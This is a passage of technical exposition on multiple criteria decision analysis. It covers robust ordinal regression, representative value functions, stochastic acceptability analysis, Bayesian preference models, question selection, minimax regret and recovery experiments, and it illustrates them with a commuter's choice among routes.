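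*Preferential reducts and constructs in robust multiple criteria ranking and sorting* (Kadziński, Corrente and colleagues, 2014) applies the same analysis to 24 countries in Asia and Australasia, ranked by how democratic they are, using five Economist Intelligence Unit scores per country. An imagined decision maker supplies five comparisons: Japan above South Korea, Fiji above Thailand, the Philippines above Mongolia, Indonesia above Malaysia, and Kyrgyzstan above Kazakhstan.

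| Country | Ranks without any comparison | Ranks with all five |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 3–12 | 3–5 |
| Philippines | 5–23 | 5–8 |
| Singapore | 4–16 | 9–15 |
| Kazakhstan | 14–23 | 16 |
| North Korea | 18–24 | 19–24 |

Five comparisons narrow some of these ranges greatly. But part of the precision comes from the model, because Kadziński and colleagues used a straight line for every criterion. With general non-decreasing functions, which include straight lines, the ranges would be at least as wide.

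### Tracing a conclusion to its reasons

Thierry saw that the weight for brakes was wrong but could not tell which of his statements had produced it. For a necessary preference, an analyst can find the statements responsible. Kadziński and colleagues look for a *preferential reduct*, a minimal set of the decision maker's statements that implies the preference. A simple procedure removes the statements one at a time and puts one back only if the preference no longer follows. The statements left at the end form a reduct.

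The reduct for the commuter's preference for Cheap over TAXI contains one statement, that BUS is better than TAXI, so someone who disagrees with the conclusion knows which judgment to reconsider.

Taiwan's range of 3–5 follows from a single statement that doesn't mention Taiwan, namely that the Philippines rank above Mongolia. Mongolia scores much better on political culture, so preferring the Philippines limits how much that criterion can count, and political culture is Taiwan's weakest score. A conclusion can also have several reducts. Four pairs of statements are each enough to give Laos its range of 19–23, and no statement belongs to all four, so withdrawing any one statement would leave that range unchanged.

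A reduct identifies the statements but does not explain the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion. Belahcene and colleagues address this by breaking a necessary preference into a chain of small trade-offs. They imagine someone choosing between two offices:

| Office | Commute (minutes) | Gym | Size (m²) | Cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 45 | no | 450 | 5,000 |
| y | 15 | yes | 180 | 12,500 |

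Three earlier comparisons between other offices imply that x is necessarily preferred, and two trade-offs are enough to explain why. A cost of 5,000 euros instead of 12,000 makes up for a commute of 50 minutes instead of 15, and 400 square metres instead of 200 makes up for the lack of a gym. Office x has both advantages, each at least as large as in these trade-offs, and its disadvantages are no larger. Most people could check this argument without seeing a value function.

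Belahcene and colleagues prove that the length of these chains has no general limit, although there is a limit when the stated comparisons use only two levels on each criterion, as they do here.

### When the compatible functions do not decide

An incomplete answer is a serious drawback when someone has to act. Becault can hire only one manager, and if the RER and both metro lines are closed, the commuter has to choose between Cheap and Fast. UTA-GMS correctly shows that their statements do not settle these choices, but that does not help them choose. Some organisations also need a score for every alternative, for instance to publish a table.

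The usual reply is to compute the necessary preferences first and then select one function that reflects them. Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2013), in *Selection of a Representative Value Function for Robust Ordinal Regression*, argue that such a function also helps people understand the robust results. In the basic procedure, which Greco and colleagues set out, the analyst

- finds every pair in which necessary preference holds in one direction only
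- maximises ε, the smallest gap in score among these pairs
- keeps ε at its maximum and minimises the largest gap among the open pairs

The result is the *representative value function*. Like UTAMP1, it widens gaps, but UTAMP1 considers only the pairs the decision maker compared. Greco shows the difference with six students graded in mathematics, physics and literature. Two have the same grades except in physics, where one is good and the other is average. UTAMP1 gives both a score of 0.83, whereas the representative function gives the better student 0.8 and the other 0.7. However, it also gives a third student 0.8, although the decision maker never said that this student and the better one were equally good.

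The commuter's case shows how much can depend on the extra rule. The next table shows the procedure applied to three lists of options. The commuter's ranking of the five routes is the same each time, and the curves can have any non-decreasing shape.

| Options in the list | ε | Score of Cheap | Score of Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five routes, Cheap and Fast | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same seven and Comfortable | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
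| The same seven and two slower versions of Fast | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Like Fast, the slower versions cost 30 and offer no chance of a seat, but they take 15 and 20 minutes. Nobody would choose either while Fast is available, and nobody with this ranking would choose Comfortable over Cheap. Yet adding these options determines whether Cheap or Fast comes first.

This happens because the function must leave a gap of at least ε between every pair that is necessarily ordered. Comfortable differs from TAXI only in taking ten minutes longer, so TAXI must score at least ε more once Comfortable is in the list. That raises the scores of BUS and then Cheap, which rank above TAXI and score only on price. The slower versions of Fast instead require gaps between the values of 20, 15 and 10 minutes, which raises the value of a short journey.

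So the representative function brings arbitrariness back, but only for the open pairs. It cannot reverse a necessary preference, since it is itself a compatible function. For Cheap and Fast, it is one more arbitrary way to complete the ranking. Its supporters could reasonably answer that it is meant to summarise the results for a particular list and so should change when the list does, but that gives the commuter no reason to choose one of these two rides over the other.

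The scores also do not show which comparisons hold for every compatible value function. With Comfortable in the list, Cheap leads Fast by 0.2, and BUS leads TAXI by the same amount. The commuter ranked BUS above TAXI, but Cheap's lead over Fast comes from the rule used to choose one function. The scores alone do not reveal this difference, so an analyst who reports them should also mark the pairs whose order varies among the compatible functions.

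*Selection of a representative value function in robust multiple criteria ranking* lets the decision maker set priorities among five targets, such as emphasising the advantages on which all compatible functions agree or reducing the differences on which they disagree. The decision maker then chooses the rule deliberately, but has to judge properties of value functions to do so, which Greco and colleagues had originally objected to asking of people. The commuter would find it easier to say whether Fast is better than Cheap.

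Newer methods keep the necessary and possible preference relations even where they change the model. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) computes both relations for decision makers who also express how far apart the reference alternatives are. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) extends the approach to choices between sets of items whose values do not simply add up. When many pairs remain undecided, Słowiński recommends sampling the compatible functions to see how often each alternative ranks higher.

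## Weighting compatible value functions by probability

Necessary preference leaves the order of Cheap and Fast open whether the compatible functions split evenly or nearly all rank the same option higher. To tell these cases apart, an analyst can put a probability distribution over the compatible functions and find the total probability of those that rank Cheap higher. *Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA), which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, works this way.

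### Shares of the compatible set

SMAA reports two kinds of share:

- the *pairwise winning index* p(a,b), the total probability of the functions with U(a) > U(b)
- the *rank acceptability index* bʳ(a), the total probability of the functions that put a in position r

If the commuter's marginal value functions are straight lines, both can be worked out by hand. The compatible functions then form a line segment, along which the weight of time runs from 0.15 to 0.621. Cheap scores higher than Fast when that weight is below 0.475. If equal lengths of the segment have equal probability, the probability that Cheap scores higher is (0.475 − 0.15)/(0.621 − 0.15), or 69%.

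Among the eight options, RER always comes first, the metro routes share second place, TAXI is seventh and Comfortable last. The other three options compete for the remaining positions:

| Option | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Fast | 31% | 8% | 61% |
| BUS | 0% | 61% | 39% |

Extreme ranking analysis would show only that Fast can finish from fourth to sixth. The shares also show that sixth place is about twice as common as fourth.

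Kadziński and Tervonen (2013), in *Robust multi-criteria ranking with additive value models and holistic pair-wise preference statements*, combined SMAA with the robust methods of the previous section. They use a decision maker's pairwise comparisons to compute the necessary and possible preferences, the probabilities of the possible ones, the range of each alternative's ranks, and their distribution within that range. They allow any non-decreasing curves and demonstrate the method by ranking 20 European countries on four criteria of university quality.

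The shares cannot replace the other results, because a possible result can have a share of 0%. With general curves, Cheap reaches its best rank of 2 only if a cut from 40 to 20 minutes is worth exactly nothing. The set of functions that meet this condition has zero volume, so that rank has a share of 0%.

### Hit-and-run sampling

With more unknowns, exact shares are hard to calculate, so analysts estimate them from a random sample of compatible functions. Drawing points at random from a larger, simpler shape and keeping those that satisfy the constraints is too wasteful when the compatible set is a small part of that shape. *Hit-and-run* sampling instead moves around inside the set:

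1. Start from a function that satisfies every inequality with room to spare.
2. Choose a random direction, meaning an amount by which to change each step. To do this, draw a random number for each step from a normal distribution, then remove the part that would break the tie or change the sum of the steps.
3. Calculate how far the function can move in that direction, and in the opposite one, before it reaches a constraint.
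4. Pick a point on the resulting segment, with every position equally likely, and continue from there.
5. Repeat many times, discarding the early points because they depend on where the process started.

Suppose the process starts at the commuter's straight-line function, with weights of 0.56 for price, 0.38 for time and 0.06 for comfort. For simplicity, suppose the direction changes only two steps, taking value from the step where price falls from 30 to 16 and adding it to the step where time falls from 20 to 10 minutes. The function can move 0.243 forwards before BUS loses its required lead over TAXI, and 0.077 backwards before RER loses its lead over METRO1. If the random draw falls three-quarters of the way along this segment, measured from the backward end, 0.163 moves from price to time. The new weights are about 0.397, 0.543 and 0.06, so this function ranks Fast above Cheap.

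If the current point is uniformly distributed over the set, the next one is too, and a long enough run approaches the uniform distribution from any starting point inside the set. *PREF-XAI* (2026), a method for choosing rules that explain a machine-learning model to a particular user, draws 10,000 sets of weights this way. One of its variants then averages them into a single set, and so uses the sample to select one function.

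With 10,000 independent draws, an estimated share of 70% would have a standard error of about half a percentage point. Successive hit-and-run points are correlated, so the real error is larger. The sample can also miss small regions: 10,000 draws would probably miss one that fills a hundred-thousandth of the set. A share of 100% in the sample therefore does not prove a necessary preference, and linear programming is still needed to do so.

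### What a uniform distribution assumes

SMAA works with any probability distribution, but most analysts use a uniform one, which gives equal volumes of the compatible set equal probability. This choice favours some criteria over others, although it looks neutral because it favours no value function over another.

If the commuter has ranked nothing, the eight steps only have to be non-negative and sum to 1. Exchanging any two steps leaves the set of allowed values unchanged, so all eight have the same average, 1/8. Price has two steps and the other two criteria have three each, so the average weights are 2/8, 3/8 and 3/8. The analytic centre gives the same weights, because the product of eight non-negative numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. In general, with no rankings, a criterion's average weight is its number of steps divided by the total number of steps.

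The choice of breakpoints therefore builds in an assumption about how important each criterion is, although the analyst may have meant only to allow more varied curves. The next table shows the effect on Cheap's share against Fast, before and after the commuter ranks the five routes with a threshold of 0.05.

| Pieces for price, time and comfort | Average weight of price before the ranking | Cheap's share before | Cheap's share after |
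|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 50% | 69% |
| 1, 3, 1 | 0.20 | 13% | 28% |
| 1, 6, 1 | 0.13 | 2% | 10% |
| 2, 3, 3 | 0.25 | 31% | 67% |

Dividing time into three pieces reverses the majority, even with the same ranking, partly because it allows curves that a straight line excludes. Going from three pieces to six leaves exactly the same combinations of scores possible, because the new breakpoints are at 35, 25 and 15 minutes and no option takes any of those times. Cheap's share still falls from 28% to 10%.

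The last row uses the breakpoints from Siskos's lecture slides. Its final share is close to the straight-line share because the ranking offsets the effect of the extra pieces for time. The tie between the metro routes links comfort to price, so adding pieces to comfort also raises the value of a low fare.

Giving every criterion the same number of pieces makes the average weights equal, but the weights vary less around that average as the number of pieces grows. With no ranking, the standard deviation of each weight is 0.24 with one piece per criterion and only 0.06 with 20, because a sum of many random steps varies little around its average. With 20 pieces, the curves also tend to be nearly straight. An analyst who adds pieces to express ignorance about the curves therefore also narrows the range of likely weights.

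The analyst could avoid both effects by drawing the three weights first and then dividing each weight among its criterion's pieces. The number of pieces would no longer affect the weights, but the range of each scale would still affect the trade-off between money and time. If each weight is at its average of one-third and the value functions are straight lines, the full range of prices is worth as much as the full range of times. With the taxi on the list, 28 units of money are worth 30 minutes, or about one minute per unit. Without the taxi, the price range shrinks to four units, which are still worth 30 minutes, or seven and a half minutes per unit, even though the commuter's tastes are the same.

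### Using the decision maker's leanings

One reply is to let the decision maker's own judgments shape the distribution. Corrente and colleagues proposed this in 2016 under the name *subjective stochastic ordinal regression*. The decision maker's firm preferences define the compatible set, as before. The decision maker may also state leanings, such as a tendency to prefer a to b. The analyst samples compatible functions and looks for probabilities that satisfy, for every leaning,

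(total probability of functions with U(a) > U(b)) ≥ (total probability of functions with U(b) > U(a)) + ε

The probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. A linear program finds the largest possible ε. If this maximum is positive, many distributions usually satisfy the conditions, so the analyst now has to choose among distributions instead of value functions. Corrente and colleagues suggest either looking for conclusions that hold under all of these distributions or averaging a sample of them.

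These choices can give very different answers. Suppose the commuter leans towards Fast over Cheap, and 310 of 1,000 sampled straight-line functions rank Fast higher. Maximising ε gives all the probability to those 310 functions, which makes the preference for Fast certain. Averaging a uniform sample of the distributions that satisfy the condition gives Fast barely more than 50%, because most ways of spreading probability over the 1,000 functions give Fast a share near 31%, and those that just reach 50% vastly outnumber those that exceed it by much.

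Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023, *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*) object that the 2016 method can also assign very different probabilities to almost identical functions. They propose taking the average of the sample as a reference function and never letting a function's probability increase with its distance from that reference. The analyst can leave the rate of decrease flexible or use a standard curve, such as a normal or exponential one.

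This gives a smoother distribution, but it can fail to represent a leaning away from the centre. On the commuter's line segment, the average function has a time weight of 0.385 and ranks Cheap ahead of Fast. Every function that favours Fast has a counterpart, equally far from the average on the other side, that favours Cheap. The two must have the same probability, so no such distribution can give Fast more than half the probability. The method would treat the commuter's leaning as an inconsistency, although 31% of the compatible functions agree with it. Using a reference function that matches the leaning would avoid this, but would require another choice.

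### Bayesian ordinal regression

All these methods exclude any function that contradicts a firm statement. If the commuter ranks BUS above TAXI by mistake, the function that describes their real preferences may have no chance of being sampled. Bayesian methods keep every function in play and treat statements as fallible evidence:

probability of U after the statements ∝ probability of U before × probability of the statements if U is true

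The first factor on the right is the *prior* and the second the *likelihood*. The result is the *posterior*, from which an analyst can calculate the same shares as in SMAA. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, apply this to additive value functions with a uniform prior. For the likelihood they use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the decision maker says that a is better than b with probability

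e^U(a) / (e^U(a) + e^U(b))

Mistakes are therefore most likely when two alternatives have similar scores. Unlike a ranking, the probabilities depend on the scale of the scores. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the decision maker would choose even the best possible alternative over the worst only 73% of the time. Multiplying the scores by a larger factor represents a more reliable decision maker.

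For example, suppose two functions have equal prior probabilities. The first scores Cheap 0.56 and Fast 0.38, and the second scores them 0.36 and 0.60. The commuter says that Fast is better. If the analyst multiplies the scores by 10, this answer has a probability of 14% under the first function and 92% under the second, so the second function's probability rises from 50% to 87%. Without the multiplication, it rises only to 55%. The size of the change therefore depends on how reliable the analyst assumes the commuter's answers are.

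Now suppose the commuter later says that Cheap is better. Hard constraints would leave no function. With the factor of 10, the first function has a probability of 61% and the second 39%. The first is more probable because it scores the two options more closely, which makes a mistake in comparing them more likely.

A method can also infer the decision maker's reliability from their answers. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* introduces B-DOR, in which the decision maker places blank cards between ranked alternatives, using more cards for larger gaps. The paper criticizes uniform sampling because the spread of sampled value functions does not narrow when an answer is confident or widen when two answers disagree. B-DOR leaves the total size of the steps free, so larger steps represent a more reliable decision maker. It also estimates the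 *thresholds*, the strengths of preference at which the decision maker adds another card.

For instance, suppose the decision maker may place at most two cards, the thresholds are 1 and 2, and the true strength of preference is 1.5. With the random error that B-DOR assumes, there is a 20% chance that the decision maker places no card, a 24% chance that they place one, a 38% chance that they place two, and an 18% chance that they put the two alternatives in the wrong order. Because every answer is possible, an inconsistent one changes the posterior without ruling out every value function.

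Breakpoints still affect the weights when a method allows for errors. In B-DOR's full Bayesian version, each step has an independent exponential prior with a mean of 1. Dividing the steps by their sum gives the uniform distribution again, so a criterion with three pieces starts with, on average, three times the weight of a criterion with one. A faster version returns only the most probable function. Its prior is highest when all steps are equal, so before any answers it gives the same weights as the analytic centre. Grillo and Zappalà, who developed B-DOR, chose these priors for mathematical reasons, including a guarantee on how well the method predicts later answers. Every criterion in their simulations had three pieces, so the simulations could not show the imbalance.

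Wang and colleagues note that a uniform prior has the most influence when there are few comparisons, and that the answers outweigh it as they accumulate. UTA usually works with few comparisons, so the choice of prior matters. An analyst who has data on how other commuters trade time against money could base the prior on that data.

### How to read a share of 70%

When an analyst reports that Cheap beats Fast with a share of 70%, the compatible functions that rank Cheap higher hold 70% of the probability. This share depends on the ranking, the threshold, the permitted curves and how the analyst spread the probability over the compatible functions. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the share but adds no information about the commuter.

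The 70% share is a 70% chance that the commuter prefers Cheap only if the distribution reasonably describes what the analyst believes about the commuter. An analyst who chose three pieces for time because the data were in steps of ten minutes has no such belief. The analyst could test the claim by collecting many pairs with shares near 70% and asking the decision makers which alternative they prefer. If the shares are well calibrated, about seven in ten should choose the favoured alternative, but the calculation does not guarantee this.

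A share does not measure strength of preference either. With straight lines, RER beats METRO1 under every compatible function, possibly by as little as 0.05, while Cheap beats Fast under only 69% of them but by as much as 0.62. The 69% also does not mean that the commuter would choose Cheap on seven mornings out of ten, because a commuter with settled preferences might choose Fast every time.

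## Asking further questions and limiting regret

Probabilities can't show whether the commuter prefers Cheap or Fast, but the commuter may be able to say, and an answer would replace an assumption with information. With straight-line curves, for example, the ranking allows a weight of time from 0.15 to 0.62. With a threshold of 0.05, the answer "Cheap" narrows that range to 0.15 to 0.45, and the answer "Fast" narrows it to 0.50 to 0.62.

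Weights between 0.45 and 0.50 give the two rides almost equal scores, but they are ruled out whichever ride the decision maker says is better. *Efficient Pairwise Preference Elicitation Allowing for Indifference* (Corrente and Greco, 2017) therefore lets the decision maker call two options equally good when their values differ by no more than a personal threshold.

### Choosing the next question

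Only pairs that necessary preference leaves open are worth asking about. With straight lines, only two of the 28 pairs among the commuter's eight options are open: Fast against Cheap and Fast against BUS. One rule is to ask the question expected to leave the fewest pairs open.

If the probability of each answer equals its share of the compatible functions, the commuter prefers Cheap to Fast with probability 69% and BUS to Fast with probability 61%. If the commuter prefers BUS to Fast, they must also prefer Cheap to Fast, because Cheap dominates BUS. That answer completes the ranking, while the opposite answer leaves the order of Cheap and Fast undecided.

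| Question | Average number of open pairs left | Average number of options that could be best if the RER and metro close |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or BUS? | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| Fast or Cheap? | 0.69 | 1 |

BUS is therefore the better comparison for someone who needs a full ranking, and Cheap for someone who needs only the best ride. In a doctoral thesis, *Nowe metody dezagregacji preferencji i analizy post factum z wykorzystaniem modelu wiedzy*, Ciomek (2019) reports that minimising the expected number of open pairs was among the most effective rules for ranking, and that minimising the expected number of options that could still be best did well for choosing the best option.

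The thesis builds on two studies. In *Heuristics for prioritizing pair-wise elicitation questions with additive multi-attribute value models*, Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017) tested rules for prioritizing questions in ranking problems, based on necessary preferences, extreme ranks, pairwise winning indices and rank acceptability indices. They compared the rules on three measures of quality in numerical tests, then had 101 people answer questions to rank 10 mobile phone packages described by four criteria. The experiment confirmed which rules worked well. Ten packages form 45 pairs, and any procedure that ignores the criteria needs at least 22 yes-or-no answers to guarantee a full ranking.

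Finding the single best option is easier. Someone who keeps the winner of each comparison and sets it against the next option needs at most m − 1 comparisons for m options, the baseline given in *Testing the efficiency of two pairwise comparison methods in discrete multiple criteria* (2003). *Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems* (Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen, 2017) looks for rules that need fewer. One group of rules counts the options that could still be best. Another uses *entropy*, which also reflects how evenly the compatible functions divide between those options. If two options could still be best, the entropy is 1 bit when each comes first under half the functions, but 0.47 bits when the split is 90% to 10%. Choosing questions carefully helped most when there were many options, few criteria and few breakpoints.

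All these rules look only one or a few steps ahead, because the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows too fast to search. They also need a way to combine the results of the possible answers, such as taking the average or the worst case. With the commuter's original breakpoints, six pairs are open, all involving Fast. Asking about Fast and METRO1 leaves either none or four open, an average of two if both answers are equally likely. Asking about Fast and Cheap leaves two or three, an average of 2.5. The question about METRO1 is therefore better on average but has a worse worst case. Ciomek suggests using the worst case for a single analysis and the average when many decision makers will answer.

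### Best-worst disaggregation

An analyst can also plan the questions in advance. In *Best-Worst Disaggregation*, the decision maker picks the best and worst of the reference alternatives, then states, on a scale from 1 to 9, how many times better the best is than each of the others and how many times better each of the others is than the worst. With r reference alternatives this takes 2r − 3 comparisons, or seven for five alternatives. Comparing the alternatives with both the best and the worst is meant to keep the first one considered from influencing later judgments too much.

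A 0–1 program chooses the smallest set of reference alternatives that covers every piece of every criterion's scale and contains no dominated alternative, since a comparison with a dominated alternative reveals little about trade-offs.

Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei, who developed the method, tried it on 38 European countries rated on six criteria of logistics performance, with two straight pieces per criterion. The program found that three reference countries were enough, and they added two more. One expert gave these answers:

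| | Estonia (best) | Hungary | Latvia | Greece | Moldova (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia is how many times better? | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| How many times better than Moldova? | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The first row puts Latvia ahead of Greece, but the second reverses their order. A single ranking could not have revealed this contradiction. The expert changed both of Greece's numbers to match Latvia's, and the answers then passed the consistency test. The test is lenient, because the answers still rated Estonia eight times as good as Moldova, even though they rated Estonia three times as good as Hungary and Hungary five times as good as Moldova, which implies a ratio of 15.

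With the revised answers, only Greece and Slovenia could still swap places among the 38 countries. The ranking was this precise partly because the answers contradicted each other, so no value function fitted all the numbers exactly and few tied for the closest fit. When the expert gave ranges such as "4 to 5 times" instead, many functions fitted without error, and the average gap between a country's best and worst rank rose from 0.05 places to about 2.2.

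The ranking also agreed closely with UTASTAR's (Kendall's τ of 0.96). But Brunelli and colleagues derived UTASTAR's input from the same answers, so the agreement does not independently confirm the expert's preferences.

Judging how many times better one option is than another is harder than ranking them, and the meaning of the ratio depends on where the scale starts. In the straight-line example with weights of 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06, RER scores 0.94 and TAXI 0.187, so RER is five times as good. If the price scale started at 58 instead of 30, both would gain the same amount of value and RER would be only twice as good, although the commuter's tastes would not have changed.

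### How much a wrong choice could cost

Sometimes the decision has to come before the questions have settled everything. The *pairwise regret* of choosing a instead of b is the most value the decision maker could lose by it:

R(a,b) = the maximum of U(b) − U(a) over all compatible value functions

The *maximum regret* of option *a* is its largest pairwise regret against any available option, and the *minimax regret* rule chooses the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, use this rule to make provisional recommendations and to guide further questions.

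With the commuter's original breakpoints, Fast's score is the weight of time and Comfortable's is the weight of comfort. Comfortable falls furthest below Fast when time has its highest compatible weight, 0.95, and comfort has zero weight, so the maximum regret of choosing Comfortable over Fast is 0.95.

The regret from choosing Fast is largest when comfort has its highest weight, 0.431. Time then weighs 0.0375, so the regret is 0.431 − 0.0375, or about 0.39. Lowering the weight of time further would not increase the regret, because the ranking would require a larger reduction in the weight of comfort. With a time weight of 0, for instance, comfort can weigh at most 0.30. Fast is therefore the safer choice, although some compatible functions rank Comfortable higher.

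The rule is less helpful for Cheap and Fast, where its recommendation depends on the permitted curves.

| Permitted curves | Maximum regret of Cheap | Maximum regret of Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Original breakpoints | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Any non-decreasing curves | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that many people find minimax regret too cautious, because one extreme function can determine the result however improbable it is. Adding an option can also change which of the others the rule recommends. They defend the rule by arguing that probabilities over value functions are hard to justify and that some clients want a guarantee. A company buying supplies, for example, may want to know the most money it could be losing, because a choice that is good on average can still turn out badly.

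### When to stop asking

Regret can also determine when to stop asking questions. In the procedure of Boutilier and colleagues, the program calculates the minimax regret and, if it exceeds a tolerance, asks a question, updates the constraints with the answer and repeats.

Suppose the RER and metro are closed, the commuter's curves are straight lines and the tolerance is 0.05. The program first recommends Cheap, but its maximum regret of 0.28 exceeds the tolerance, so the program asks the commuter to compare Fast and BUS. If the commuter prefers BUS, Cheap is certainly best and its regret falls to 0. If the commuter prefers Fast, the weight of time must be at least 0.46. Fast then has a maximum regret of 0.02, so the program recommends it and stops. Cheap could still be better, but by no more than 0.02, so another question would help the commuter very little.

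The regret calculation can also be used to choose the next question. Boutilier and colleagues ask about the values that make up the recommended option and the rival that could beat it by the most. They found this worked much better than always asking about the most uncertain value in the model, even though that rule gives stronger guarantees about how fast regret will fall. A precise answer about a quality that no leading option has may not improve the decision.

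In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) tested a probabilistic stopping rule for the analytic hierarchy process. Their program stops asking questions when there is at most a 10% chance that its leading option falls more than 5% short of the best, or when it reaches a limit on extra questions. In simulations with 11 or 15 alternatives, the rule saved between 11% and 36% of the extra questions allowed. Most of the savings came when the simulated answers were accurate. With the noisiest answers and 15 alternatives, 72% of the runs reached the limit without meeting the 10% condition.

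Among the runs that did meet it, at most 9.5% had a loss above 5%. That share rose to about 17% when the answers were noisy and the program started from a more optimistic assumption about errors, so this guarantee also depends on an assumption that the decision maker did not supply.

### Regret depends on the unit

A regret of 0.39 is 39% of the difference in value between an imaginary journey with the worst level on every criterion and one with the best. That difference equals 1 under every compatible function only because the functions are normalised. The commuter never said that it represents the same satisfaction under each function.

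Another choice of unit can reverse the recommendation. With straight lines, an analyst can convert each function's regret into the amount of money, or the number of minutes, that the commuter would consider equally valuable:

| Unit | Maximum regret of Cheap | Maximum regret of Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised value | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Money | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| Minutes | 13 | 124 |

All three rows use the same compatible functions. Cheap is much safer when losses are measured in normalised value or minutes, but Fast is slightly safer when they are measured in money. Functions that put a high weight on time give each unit of money little value, so a modest loss in value converts to a large sum. Money is probably the easiest unit for setting a tolerance, since a commuter can say whether a possible loss of five units justifies another question. It works less well when the curve for price bends,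 because a unit of money then has different values at different fares.

### Tired, mistaken and undecided people

Few people would carefully compare every pair in a long list. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's program chooses each question in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so computing time is not the obstacle. An analyst can limit fatigue by accepting a larger regret, but a tired decision maker may still answer carelessly before the program stops.

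A mistaken answer can do more harm than no answer. Suppose the commuter's true weight of time is 0.40, so BUS is better than Fast, but they say the opposite by mistake. The program then excludes the true function, recommends Fast and reports a maximum regret of 0.02, although the actual loss from choosing Fast instead of Cheap is 0.14. Maximum regret is calculated only over the functions that remain, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a wrong answer excluded the true one.

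Some answers contradict the model whatever the weights. Bocconi University describes an experiment on mobile phone packages in which some people who saw packages with extremely large allowances would pay more for a package with fewer minutes than for an otherwise identical one with more. No value function that rises with the number of minutes can represent that choice.

The most informative questions may also be the most error-prone. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes an approach to designing questions in which one criterion is *choice balance*, meaning that either answer should be about equally likely. Late in an interview the remaining functions resemble one another, so a pair of alternatives that divides them evenly will have nearly equal scores under all of them, and the decision maker has to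 judge a very small difference. One remedy, which Bertsimas and O'Hair proposed in 2013, is to let the program treat a limited number of past answers as reversed, so that later questions stay useful even if some answers were wrong. This leaves a larger set of functions and therefore requires more questions.

People may also form their preferences while answering. Most questioning methods assume that the answers reveal a fixed value function, and Boutilier and colleagues explicitly set aside the effects of wording and the possibility that preferences form during the interview. A commuter who has never thought about paying 30 for a ten-minute journey might answer differently after ten questions about time than after ten about money. Repeating an early question at the end can reveal such a change. If the commuter stands by the new answer, the analyst should withdraw the old one instead of treating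 the difference as noise.

The logistics expert's revision is hard to interpret for the same reason. The program showed the expert which ranges of numbers would remove the contradiction between Greece and Latvia, and the expert then gave the two countries identical numbers. The expert may have realised that the countries were equally good, or may just have chosen an easy way to remove the contradiction.

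## How well the remedies recover known preferences

An analyst cannot tell whether a remedy has recovered a real person's preferences without asking that person. Researchers comparing many remedies therefore usually invent decision makers with known value functions and measure how close each remedy comes to those functions.

### Invented decision makers

A *recovery experiment* usually has five steps:

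1. Choose a "true" value function, often at random.
2. Use it to rank a few reference alternatives.
3. Give each remedy that ranking and no other information about the function.
4. Compare the remedy's results for other alternatives with the true ones.
5. Repeat with new functions and alternatives, and average the scores.

For rankings, the score is usually Kendall's τ. For a single choice, it is the share of runs in which the remedy finds the true best alternative. For sorting, it is the share of alternatives that the remedy puts in the right category. Researchers can measure stability without a true function by removing one example at a time and refitting.

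The commuter's eight options show how much the choice of score matters. Suppose researchers invent many commuters who have straight-line value functions and rank the five routes the same way. Their weights of time are spread evenly over the range the ranking allows, 0.15 to 0.62. A remedy that selects the middle function ranks Cheap above BUS and BUS above Fast. Of the invented commuters, 61% agree with this order, 8% put Fast between the other two, and 31% put Fast above both.

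On average, the remedy gets 0.7 of the 28 pairs wrong, so its average τ is 0.95 if the tie between the metro routes counts as an agreement. But the ranking had already settled all but two of the pairs. On those two, the remedy is right 65% of the time, which gives a τ of 0.30. If the RER and both metro lines close, the remedy picks the wrong ride for 31% of the commuters.

A high τ can therefore come mostly from comparisons that every remedy gets right. Excluding the reference alternatives from the score removes some of these comparisons, but dominance may still determine the order of many of the remaining pairs.

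### Belgian road projects

Beuthe and Scannella tested their own rules, UTAMP1 and UTAMP2, on 353 road projects that Belgium was considering in the early 1980s. In place of a decision maker, they used a formula from the Belgian road research centre, a weighted sum of six scores for matters such as safety, traffic and the state of the existing road. They used the formula to rank 25 invented reference projects, selected from 15,625 possible combinations by a fractional factorial plan. With each rule, they then fitted a function to that ranking and used it to rank the 353 real projects. They repeated the test after replacing the formula's linear terms with concave ones, so that each further improvement was worth less than the one before.

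| Rule | τ, straight lines | Shared top 50, straight lines | τ, concave curves | Shared top 50, concave curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of extreme solutions | 0.911 | 94% | 0.899 | 86% |
| UTAMP1 | 0.872 | 90% | 0.868 | 86% |
| UTAMP2 | 0.965 | 98% | 0.930 | 92% |

These scores are high partly because the task was fairly easy. If the six criteria were uncorrelated, equally spread and roughly normally distributed, an analyst who asked no questions and gave them equal weights would reach a τ of about 0.80 with the straight-line formula, not far below UTAMP1's 0.872.

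UTAMP2 may have done so well because its objective suited the formula. Every criterion in the formula counts, and the four steps on each criterion are equal, so even the smallest step is worth 0.025. UTAMP2 favors value functions whose smallest step is large, and the smallest step in its solution was 0.026. With the concave curves, its average error in the marginal values rose from 0.0035 to 0.0082, though it remained the best of the three rules. Neither test included a decision maker like Thierry, who cared little about improvements over part of a scale. Each formula was also tried with only one set of reference projects, so luck could have affected the order of the rules.

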